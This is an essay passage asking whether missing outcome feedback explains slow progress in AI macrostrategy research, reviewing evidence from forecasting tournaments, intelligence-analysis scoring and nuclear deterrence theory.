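Weather forecasting is the usual example of a kind environment, and Hogarth himself used it, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and soon makes a similar forecast. The rain forecasters in Brier's 1950 paper were overconfident, but by 1984 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that meteorologists were well calibrated about rain. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) mentions similar results for expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get clear, repeated feedback.

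Doctors did much worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. The doctors estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and the researchers checked the estimates against chest X-rays. When doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, fewer than a quarter of the patients had pneumonia. In ordinary practice a doctor may never learn whether such an estimate was right, since some patients recover anyway and others go elsewhere.

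Meteorologists differ from doctors in more than feedback. They also have better models, and missing pneumonia may do more harm than suspecting it too often, so doctors have a reason to lean towards high estimates. Comparisons within a profession avoid some of these problems. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail, and that auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. They call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Hail may be harder to predict for reasons other than feedback, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

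### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts, who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, gave about 82,000 probability estimates. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it or no change.

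On average, the experts did worse than if they had given all three futures equal probabilities, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Experts who drew on many ideas and qualified their views did better than those who explained everything with one big idea, but even they did not beat the best statistical rules.

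Tetlock also tested whether experts learned from being wrong. He asked some of them in advance how much a given outcome should change their confidence in their own view of a country or conflict. When the outcome favoured their view, their confidence rose roughly as much as their earlier answers implied, but when it went against them, they changed their minds far less. Many explained this feedback away, even though they had said beforehand what it would mean. Some said that their prediction had nearly come true, and others that they had only got the timing wrong.

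Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for the experts' poor results. They think large historical developments are too complex to predict, and ask readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. On this view, long-term political forecasters work in a "zero-validity" environment, where no available cue predicts the outcome, so no amount of feedback would help.

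But Tetlock's results would also make sense if useful cues existed but nobody had had a good chance to learn them. Kahneman himself says that experts get "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term judgments. The missing-feedback explanation requires this second reading, because feedback can only help if there is something to learn. A later tournament tested whether political events are predictable by giving forecasters regular scores and questions that resolved sooner.

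### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. In one group, the Good Judgment Project, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues ran experiments on their own forecasters. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

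In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to different training and ways of working. Some had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes learning either to imagine a wider range of scenarios or to reason with probabilities. The probability training covered base rates (how often similar events have happened), averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. In each group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the range of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25. The project also ran prediction markets, in which people trade on what will happen.

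At the end of the first year, the project named the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The project paid other participants for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy, but everyone could see their own score and a leaderboard.

Mellers and colleagues report the following average Brier scores for the second year. The scores use Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

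| How people worked | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Scores improve from left to right because the deadline gets closer and news comes in, so the improvement isn't evidence that people were learning to forecast. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week of a question as trained people working alone did in the last week.

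Training helped in all four years of the tournament. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained people working alone scored 6–12% better than untrained ones, though the training took at most an hour. Working in teams helped more. Team members shared news articles and explained their reasons, and members who commented more also tended to be more accurate.

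*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) found that the superforecasters kept their lead two years in a row. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Political events a few months away are therefore at least partly predictable, so politics as a whole is not a zero-validity environment, though longer horizons may be different.

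### How much of the gain came from learning?

The second-year scores give a rough breakdown of where the improvement came from. In the middle weeks of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.39 and superforecasters scored 0.19, a difference of 0.20. Training accounts for 0.03 of this (from 0.39 to 0.36) and teamwork for another 0.08 (to 0.28). The remaining 0.09, or 45%, is the difference between an ordinary trained team and an elite one.

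The first two steps come from randomised comparisons, but the last doesn't. The project chose superforecasters for their accuracy, then gave them able colleagues and a flattering title. They worked much harder than forecasters in ordinary teams, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question instead of 1.6 and answering 95 questions instead of 61. Mellers and colleagues think that top performers also gained skill faster by working together, but the scores don't show how much of their advantage came from this rather than from talent and effort.

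None of the steps measures what people learned from seeing how their own forecasts turned out. To measure that, the project would have needed to hide the scores from a random group of forecasters, and it didn't. The closest available comparison is between forecasters returning for another year and those who had just joined.

Chang and colleagues compared tournament veterans with newcomers and found no significant benefit from an earlier year of participation. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39. Trained veterans scored 0.34 and trained newcomers 0.35. In the third year, veterans did slightly worse than newcomers in both groups.

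This comparison probably understates learning. The project had already moved some of the best veterans to elite teams, although it took only five people from each condition. Veterans also chose to come back, and may have differed from those who didn't. In the third year, some of the "newcomers" came from rival teams in the same tournament, so they may already have had plenty of practice. Still, if a year of scores had made ordinary forecasters much better, some improvement would probably be visible here.

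Forecasters improved within each year, with or without training. They may have been learning, or more of the open questions may have been close to their deadlines. People who made more forecasts per question were also more accurate. Chang and colleagues call this targeted practice, but people who change a forecast are mostly responding to news about the question and don't yet know whether their forecast was right.

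Other evidence does show that people can learn from outcomes. Chang and colleagues cite several experiments in which feedback on probability judgments improved calibration and discrimination. They conclude that feedback is necessary for improvement but probably not sufficient. This is consistent with the tournament, where everyone had feedback and the differences had other causes.

One question from the first year shows how a single outcome can mislead. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation between government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved to yes. Trained teams scored a very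 poor 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Someone who judged by this question alone would have wrongly concluded that training and teamwork make forecasts worse.

### Averaging away noise

Forecasts can also become more accurate without anyone knowing more about the world. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate three things that affect accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that correlates with the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome.

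They illustrate the difference with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.1875 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, which improves the average to 0.125. A third forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first. This forecaster says 50% and 0% as often as the second does, but averages 0.25, which is worse than the score of the forecaster who saw no toss.

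If *n* people each see a different unrelated toss and average their forecasts, most of their errors cancel. The average score of the combined forecast is

0.1875 + 0.0625/*n*

which is 0.25 for one person and about 0.194 for ten. The group has almost reached the score of someone who sensibly says 25% every time, though none of its members has learned anything about the coin.

Satopää and colleagues applied this method to the Good Judgment Project and found that noise reduction accounted for the largest share of the improvement from each of the project's three interventions: training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters. This was true even of training meant to correct biases. Commoncog, a website about expertise, quotes an earlier account of the work in which Satopää gave a rule of thumb that about half of the improvement came from noise reduction.

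The project also used statistics to combine individual forecasts. Its best method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense when forecasters have different information, because if several each have a separate reason to say 70%, their reasons together justify a higher figure. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and make better use of information.

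An older study shows that consistency alone can improve accuracy. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg used test profiles from 861 patients to study how 29 clinicians told psychosis from neurosis. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give each part of the test, then used those weights in a formula to make new diagnoses. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Goldberg derived the weights without using information about which diagnoses had been right, so the improvement came from applying each clinician's own approach more consistently rather than from feedback on outcomes.

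Macrostrategy researchers could use some of these methods without waiting for events. They could average independent estimates, break a question into parts the same way each time, or answer it twice, months apart, and compare their answers. These steps would reduce noise, but they can't correct a mistaken assumption that everyone shares. If every forecaster in the coin game wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the average will be wrong too, however many people take part.

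### Who learned from the scores

Outcomes still mattered a great deal to the project's success, because its organisers needed scores to identify the superforecasters. The organisers also revised the training after watching what the best forecasters did. So the missing-feedback explanation may be right that outcomes are important but wrong about who benefits most from them, since individual forecasters in the tournament may have learned little from their own scores.

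This suggests that a lack of outcomes makes it harder for AI macrostrategy researchers to correct themselves and for readers to tell whose judgment deserves more weight. The tournament evidence is much stronger for the second problem. But it took dozens of answers per person in a year to identify the superforecasters. Macrostrategy researchers rarely make that many forecasts, and few of the forecasts they make resolve within a year.

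### Forecasts over decades

The tournament's questions lasted months, while many strategic claims are about events decades away. Someone who started making 25-year forecasts at 30 would see the first results at 55 and have little time left to learn from them.

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, published *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a review of past attempts to forecast at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because forecasters often described the future too vaguely for anyone to say whether they were right, and they seldom gave probabilities. In most cases he could not compare their forecasts with a simple rule, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. The studies also contained little information about which methods had worked. The review therefore leaves open whether long-range forecasting is possible,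 because hardly anyone had tested it properly.

Tetlock had collected some forecasts that make a better test. In a 2023 paper on "slow-motion variables" in world politics, he and three colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders because both happen slowly, so forecasters might have a chance of predicting them. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists did, but had no such advantage on borders.

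Accuracy also declined faster on topics where specialists had no advantage over short periods. This is some reason for hope, because short-range scores may show which subjects are worth forecasting further ahead. But they don't necessarily show which people to trust. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

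The nuclear result also depends heavily on which events happened to occur. Forecasts can be scored against only one history, so a single event can decide whether expertise seems to help. The researchers calculated that specialists would have had a larger advantage if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and no advantage if there had been a nuclear war.

Kahneman and Klein probably went too far in treating long-term political forecasting as hopeless in general, but the evidence against them comes from a slow-moving subject with decades of history. AI development is faster and more recent. In 1997, a specialist on nuclear weapons could study how several countries had acquired them, but people forecasting the effects of superhuman AI have no earlier case to study.

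### Better forecasts without a theory of politics

Scored forecasts can show who is accurate without showing why. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions that reveal which people, teams or algorithms make more accurate estimates on which topics. This is useful to a government that wants to know the chance of a war, but a researcher who wants to understand what causes wars needs more than accuracy scores.

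The Good Judgment Project tested some ideas from political science. From the third year, its training told people to consider powerful actors and what they want, the rules and customs of institutions, other political perspectives, and unexpected events. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters did better when they said they had compared an event with a class of similar events, but found no such benefit from the political principles.

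This is weak evidence against the political principles, because forecasters chose when to use them. Forecasts were also less accurate when people said they had looked back at their mistakes, probably because they did this after a bad forecast. Similarly, they may have turned to political analysis when a question was hard. The principles are also very broad. "Know what powerful people want" is good advice, but it is too general to predict what a particular leader will do.

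The tournament did produce cumulative research on forecasting itself. The project based its training on earlier studies of judgment, tested the training on new questions and revised it. Satopää and colleagues then used the same data to investigate why the methods had worked. Later researchers can use the training, the data and the statistical model without repeating the experiment. People can use this research to make forecasts, but they can learn very little from it about how governments behave.

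One reason is that the project did not need a theory of politics. Chang and colleagues say they designed the training to win the tournament and did not try to isolate the effect of each principle. US intelligence agencies judged the questions by their relevance to national security, not by whether two theories of politics disagreed on the answers. A superforecaster could do well on hundreds of these questions by starting from base rates and reading the news carefully.

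The forecasters' reasons might still contain more general knowledge. They wrote more than 13,000 explanations in the fourth year alone, and Chang and colleagues suggest analysing the text to learn how the best forecasters think. This may produce lessons for other forecasters, as interviews with skilled neonatal nurses identified cues that other nurses could learn. But sick babies show many of the same signs, whereas a forecaster's reasons for doubting that Berlusconi would resign may not help much in predicting anything else.

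In their 2023 paper, Tetlock and his colleagues proposed a way to learn more about theories from forecasts. Rival schools of thought would jointly choose questions on which their predictions differ, bet on the answers, and commit in advance to changing their beliefs by a certain amount depending on the results. Each result would then count for or against an explanation as well as a forecaster. But the experts in Tetlock's earlier research had also said in advance how far they would change their minds, and many of them didn't do so.

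## What does intelligence analysis show about keeping score?

Intelligence analysts judge matters that are rare, secret and disputed, and for decades few agencies scored their judgments. Researchers have since found ways to score many of these judgments, even vaguely worded ones. One group of analysts was fairly accurate without routine scoring, which at first seems to count against the idea that AI macrostrategy research fails to accumulate because it lacks feedback.

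### From "serious possibility" to percentages

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies warned senior officials that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had approved the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65% in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

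No attack came. A member who meant 20% by the sentence would have had a Brier score of 0.04, and one who meant 80% would have had 0.64.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave a range of odds for each of five expressions. Some people pasted it on their office walls and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". He agreed with the poets that many readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully a writer chooses the words. But he thought writers liked phrases such as "serious possibility" because they sound definite and let the writer avoid responsibility. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same issue of the CIA's journal, reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

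Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, describes a later attempt to use numbers. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began to put percentages in some of its reports. It asked 750 readers what they thought, and most of the 128 who replied were in favour. The agency extended the practice, but it faded within a few years, probably because the officials who had pushed for it left and many other readers were content with "probably". An analyst who took part said the percentages hadn't always worked well, partly because nobody consistently tracked whether the judgments were accurate.

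According to National Intelligence University, the attacks of September 2001 and a badly mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require in 2004 that evaluators check how well intelligence reports expressed uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It ties seven expressions of likelihood to numerical ranges.

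| Kent's expression | Kent's range | Directive 203 | Range in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| (none) | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| (none) | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

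Kent's table had no expression for a 15% chance. He would have called a 90% chance "almost certain", but it is now called only "very likely".

When verbal terms have fixed ranges, a third party can score forecasts that use them with little error. If "likely" means 55% to 80%, a scorer who treats it as 67.5%, the midpoint, is off by at most 12.5 percentage points. If the analyst's own probability was right, an error of that size adds 0.125², or about 0.016, to the expected Brier score. By the same calculation, reading "serious possibility" as 20% when the writer meant 80% adds 0.36.

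This assumes that writers and readers use the table. In 2019 Wintle and colleagues found that the US scheme produced less shared understanding than one would expect for such important messages, although their measure may have been too strict, according to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*.

The directive also lists accuracy among its standards and tells analysts not to avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong. An evaluator can check most of the other standards, such as clear argument and good use of sources, as soon as an analyst finishes a report, but can check accuracy only once the outcome is known. For years reviewers mainly graded how analysts had worked. By 2016 ODNI had also begun to check systematically whether key judgments were accurate.

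### Accurate but underconfident

The largest early study of real intelligence forecasts came from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from analysts' ordinary reports with what happened. Most of the forecasts were in words, which they converted into probabilities. Mandel gives examples in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. A judgment that two countries were "very unlikely" to decide on an offensive war within six months counted as 1 in 10, and a judgment that distrust was "almost certain" to keep two parties from forming a stronger alliance counted as 9 in 10.

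Both calibration and discrimination were very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and analysts did better on easy questions than on hard ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they expressed more doubt than their record justified. For example, suppose events that analysts call 75% likely happen 90% of the time. Someone has to collect the results to notice this, but can then replace 75% with 90% and improve the expected Brier score by (0.75 − 0.90)², or 0.0225, without learning anything new about the Middle East.

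Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. But they could convert only 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers. If analysts used vaguer words for the questions they found hardest, leaving out the other 44% made the analysts look better at forecasting than they were.

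The questions may also have been fairly easy. Both of Mandel's examples predict that little will change, one by giving an event a low probability and the other by giving an event a high one. Someone who always expected the status quo could therefore score well on discrimination too. The project also began about seven years before the first paper appeared, so some analysts may have known that somebody would check their forecasts.

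### Two thousand overconfident officials

A much larger group of officials made the opposite mistake. Jeffrey Friedman, who teaches government at Dartmouth, reports in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In surveys given during courses at military colleges, they judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, making 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so Friedman could score the answers at once.

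When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Those judgments have an average Brier score of about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 the officials would have scored by answering 50%. All nineteen groups in the study were overconfident, and 96% of participants would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. The officials were roughly as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys. Whatever feedback the officials had received in their careers had not corrected their overconfidence.

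They were also too ready to believe whichever statement they were reading. Statements to which they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, while their 90% judgments were off by 33 points. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes how Friedman tested for this bias. He asked half of one group for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, and a higher total shows a bias towards saying yes.

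Friedman also found that officials became substantially less overconfident and more accurate after two minutes of training, in which he showed them data on how overconfident people usually are. They improved by learning from other people's results, before seeing any of their own. He measured the improvement in the surveys, not in the officials' later work.

The survey method probably explains much of the contrast with Canada. Friedman measured quick intuitions, and says they don't reflect real-world judgments, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports. Professional caution may matter too. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes analyst training for warning about overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence. Such training may teach analysts to hedge everything.

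Advice that helps one group can therefore hurt another. Suppose the analysts who said 75% when they should have said 90% took Friedman's training and lowered their answer to 65%. The avoidable part of their Brier score would rise from 0.0225 to 0.0625. An agency has to score its own judgments to know which way to correct them.

### Reports against a prediction market

In 2010 ODNI launched an internal prediction market, where staff from several agencies used points to trade on future events. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market's accuracy with that of forecasts in the agencies' written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports and turned most of them into precise questions. In an example they made up, a warning of "widespread fighting" between two groups becomes a question about whether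 at least 100 members of the groups, including at least ten from each, will die within one week.

Five experienced analysts then read the reports and wrote down the probability each one implied. For 83 questions, at least two analysts read the same report, and on 22 of these their answers differed by 50 percentage points or more. Kent had also found large differences when he questioned his colleagues six decades earlier.

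The market was more accurate. Its probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome (1 or 0), while the probabilities readers drew from the reports were 0.416 away. Fresher news may partly explain the market's lead, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the lead was largest when this delay was short and almost disappeared when it was long, the opposite of what we would expect if news explained it. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the average error fell only to 0.394.

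The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* objects that the readers' own forecasts, made individually after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's. It also doubts that the readers interpreted the reports correctly, because their interpretations correlated strongly with their own opinions. Stastny and Lehner had found that readers' opinions had some influence on their interpretations but considered it small. Their study is therefore better evidence that the reports were vague than that a market forecasts better than experienced analysts.

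Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Readers took the reports to give 24 events a chance of around 70%, and eight of them happened. The market gave similar odds to 15 events, and four of them happened. Stastny and Lehner compare several studies using a calibration index, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Its square root roughly measures how far off the probabilities were.

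| Forecasts | Calibration index | Square root, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence reports (2014 study) | 0.016 | 13 |
| Tetlock's political experts | 0.025 | 16 |
| US prediction market | 0.047 | 22 |
| US reports, as the readers understood them | 0.097 | 31 |

The Canadian analysts may not have been better than the American ones. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their own questions were unusually hard, and the two studies converted words into numbers differently.

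Some readers learned things from the reports besides the forecasts. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the probability that the report implied, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate than the reader's first one. Stastny and Lehner think these readers drew a better conclusion than the report did from its account of what was driving events. The cases are few, and thinking about the question for longer might have had the same effect. Still, the result suggests that a report can contain useful knowledge even if its forecast is poor.

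The market closed in 2020, the same year the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform where officials from many departments forecast world events. Such a platform scores its users, but it can score the written reports that ministers read only if someone turns those reports into forecasting questions.

### Inquiries after Iraq

Agencies also learn from inquiries into their failures. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no such arsenal. In 2005 the official commission that investigated the failure reported that analysts had not adequately explained the assumptions behind their most important judgments.

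An inquiry can provide cognitive feedback that a Brier score can't, by showing which assumption failed and why nobody questioned it.

Inquiries can mislead because people hold them after disasters. Suppose an agency calls 1,000 statements 95% likely and is perfectly calibrated, so that 50 of them are false. An inquiry into the most damaging of the 50 will probably find that analysts were confident and gave too little weight to contrary evidence. It might recommend less confidence everywhere, even though the agency's probabilities were right. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* warns that experts who assess themselves only through critical reviews often learn lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

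Inquiries also tend to move analysts' threshold for warning back and forth. After a surprise attack, critics want them to warn on weaker evidence, and after a false alarm such as Iraq, critics want them to wait for stronger evidence. Each change reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Getting better at telling real threats from false ones would reduce both, but people can't tell from one failure whether analysts have improved at this.

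After Iraq, Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, reviewed the wider record of US intelligence. He found that it had called events correctly about three times out of four, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the calls were, but nobody could have estimated it by studying Iraq alone.

### Techniques that agencies adopted before testing them

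Agencies also tried to prevent failures by telling analysts how to reason. Directive 203 requires techniques that reveal and reduce bias. One well-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists possible explanations along the top of a grid and evidence down the side, marks where the evidence contradicts an explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

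Agencies taught this method for years before anyone tested it rigorously. In a 2018 trial, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave a probability problem to analysts who had just learned the method and to colleagues who had not. The trained group was slightly less accurate. The researchers then cut the error by more than half with simple arithmetic, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts.

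This was one artificial problem, and the grid might still help analysts explain their reasoning to others. But the result fits a complaint in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies put great effort into reducing bias and almost none into reducing noise. Missing outcomes were also not the only obstacle to learning, since agencies could have tested the technique at any time on problems with known answers.

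### Why agencies resisted keeping score

Kent's office tried to check its work. Between 1955 and 1962 it produced nearly 150 "validity studies", which compared earlier estimates with later events. It mostly classed judgments as valid, flawed or impossible to assess, and gave no percentages. Some of the studies contained real lessons. In a 1958 review of estimates about the Soviet Union, for example, the office attributed the worst political errors to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. But the office was unhappy with the studies and relieved when they gradually stopped.

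Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, says in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that he tried to count right and wrong judgments and calculate a batting average, but found it impossible. There were about 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional or too easy to be worth counting. Sometimes the United States changed its policy after an estimate, perhaps because of it, and the predicted event never happened. In the 1970s another group kept score of political estimates for a year and found that half of the events never resolved.

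Some of these difficulties are manageable. A reviewer can take a sample of 25,000 judgments and allow for easy questions by comparing analysts' accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting that nothing will change. Forecasts that alter policy are a harder problem, as they are in debates about AI.

Analysts have also argued that accuracy is the wrong goal. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, records several versions. One is that an early warning is more useful than an accurate one that comes too late. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but analysts can warn early and still say the event has only a 20% chance of happening. Another is that good analysis sometimes leads to a wrong forecast and bad analysis to a right one, but this matters much less over many forecasts.

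The objection that policymakers need understanding and options more than forecasts is harder to answer. An analyst could be accurate about events that no minister cares about, and Kerr concluded that the best test of intelligence is how useful it is to policymakers. But usefulness is hard to measure, and an agency that judges itself only by whether its readers are satisfied may never discover that it is misleading them.

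Other reasons were less respectable. Kent noticed that people who ask for impossible estimates often won't accept "we don't know", and that analysts respond with wording that nobody can hold against them. Many customers didn't ask for anything better, and a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little concern about the lack of explicit probabilities.

### Where the comparison with AI macrostrategy breaks down

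Macrostrategy researchers could adopt a table like the one in Directive 203 now, and others could then score predictions that use words such as "likely". But the table helps only when the predicted event is clearly defined. A lethal clash between two militias can be defined by the number of deaths, but it is much harder to say what would count as AI development "going well".

The Canadian analysts' accuracy doesn't show that macrostrategy researchers could become accurate without feedback. The analysts weren't routinely scored, but they may still have learned how their forecasts turned out. Someone who follows a country every day and predicts that it won't start a war within six months will hear about it if it does. Macrostrategy researchers often have neither a score nor an outcome to learn from.

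Kent separated two kinds of uncertainty. The first concerns facts that somebody already knows, such as whether a newly photographed airfield is military. The second concerns things that may be unknowable, such as whether the airfield's owner will lengthen the runway, because the owner may not have decided yet. The question of Iraq's weapons was of the first kind, so searchers could eventually settle it. The speed of an AI takeoff depends on technology that doesn't exist and decisions that nobody has made.

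Intelligence analysts are also supposed to say what a rival is likely to do and leave elected leaders to decide how to respond. Directive 203 forbids them to shape their judgments to support a particular policy. Macrostrategy researchers, by contrast, try to say what people should do, and even an agency with perfect scores would have no experience of testing such claims.

An agency can order all its analysts to use the same seven expressions and submit to review, whereas nobody has that authority over macrostrategy researchers. But much of the researchers' work is public, which gives them an advantage over the agencies. Stastny and Lehner had only one to four readers for each question because few people had permission to see the reports. For a published macrostrategy paper, a critic could ask a hundred readers what probability each claim implies and learn within a week whether they agree.

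## Is missing feedback the cause, or one cause among several?

Missing outcome feedback is probably one cause among several. Mathematics accumulates without it. Psychologists had plenty of data, but according to one of the field's best-known critics, they built little that lasted. Researchers seem to need a reliable way to reject claims, and waiting for outcomes is only one way to do that.

If missing feedback keeps research from accumulating, fields whose researchers never see outcomes should stagnate. Within a field, research should accumulate faster on questions where outcomes arrive sooner. And when researchers start to get more feedback, their work should accumulate better. Comparisons between fields draw on the longest record, but fields differ in many ways besides feedback, and the few discussed here are not a random sample.

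### Nuclear strategy without a nuclear war

Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and its enemy had none. Nuclear strategists have therefore never seen a nuclear war between nuclear-armed countries, the event they most want to understand. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* describes a powerful set of ideas, "based largely on deductive reasoning", that began to emerge almost as soon as the first bomb fell. In the 1950s and 1960s, theorists such as Thomas Schelling focused on how a country could make its threats believable.

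*Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, uses a small game to explain the problem. A challenger decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender either gives in or fights. Both consider a nuclear war the worst possible result. The defender will therefore give in, and the challenger attacks because it knows this. This is awkward for a theory meant to explain how nuclear weapons keep the peace.

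Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance. Nobody would believe a defender who threatened to start a nuclear war on purpose, but the defender can threaten to do something that might let the crisis get out of control. Suppose the challenger would gain 10 by winning, the defender would lose 50 by giving in, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. The challenger will then accept a risk of war of up to about 1% (10/1,010), and the defender will accept up to 5% (50/1,000). If the defender can raise the risk to 3%, the challenger does better not to mount a challenge, even though neither side would choose war.

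Critics found weaknesses in this answer even though no nuclear war had tested it. It assumes that countries can stumble into wars nobody chose, and the favourite example was the outbreak of the First World War. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reviewed the evidence on July 1914 and found little sign that leaders had lost control of events. The scholars Zagare and Kilgour dropped the assumption that war is the worst result for everybody. In their version, a threat is believable only if the defender would rather fight than give in, which is true of only some countries.

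Their theory also implied that peace is more stable when only one side wants to change the status quo than when both do. Scholars could check this against ordinary wars. According to *Deterrence theory*, an analysis of how countries settled their military disputes strongly supported it, since settlements that one side imposed lasted longer than negotiated ones.

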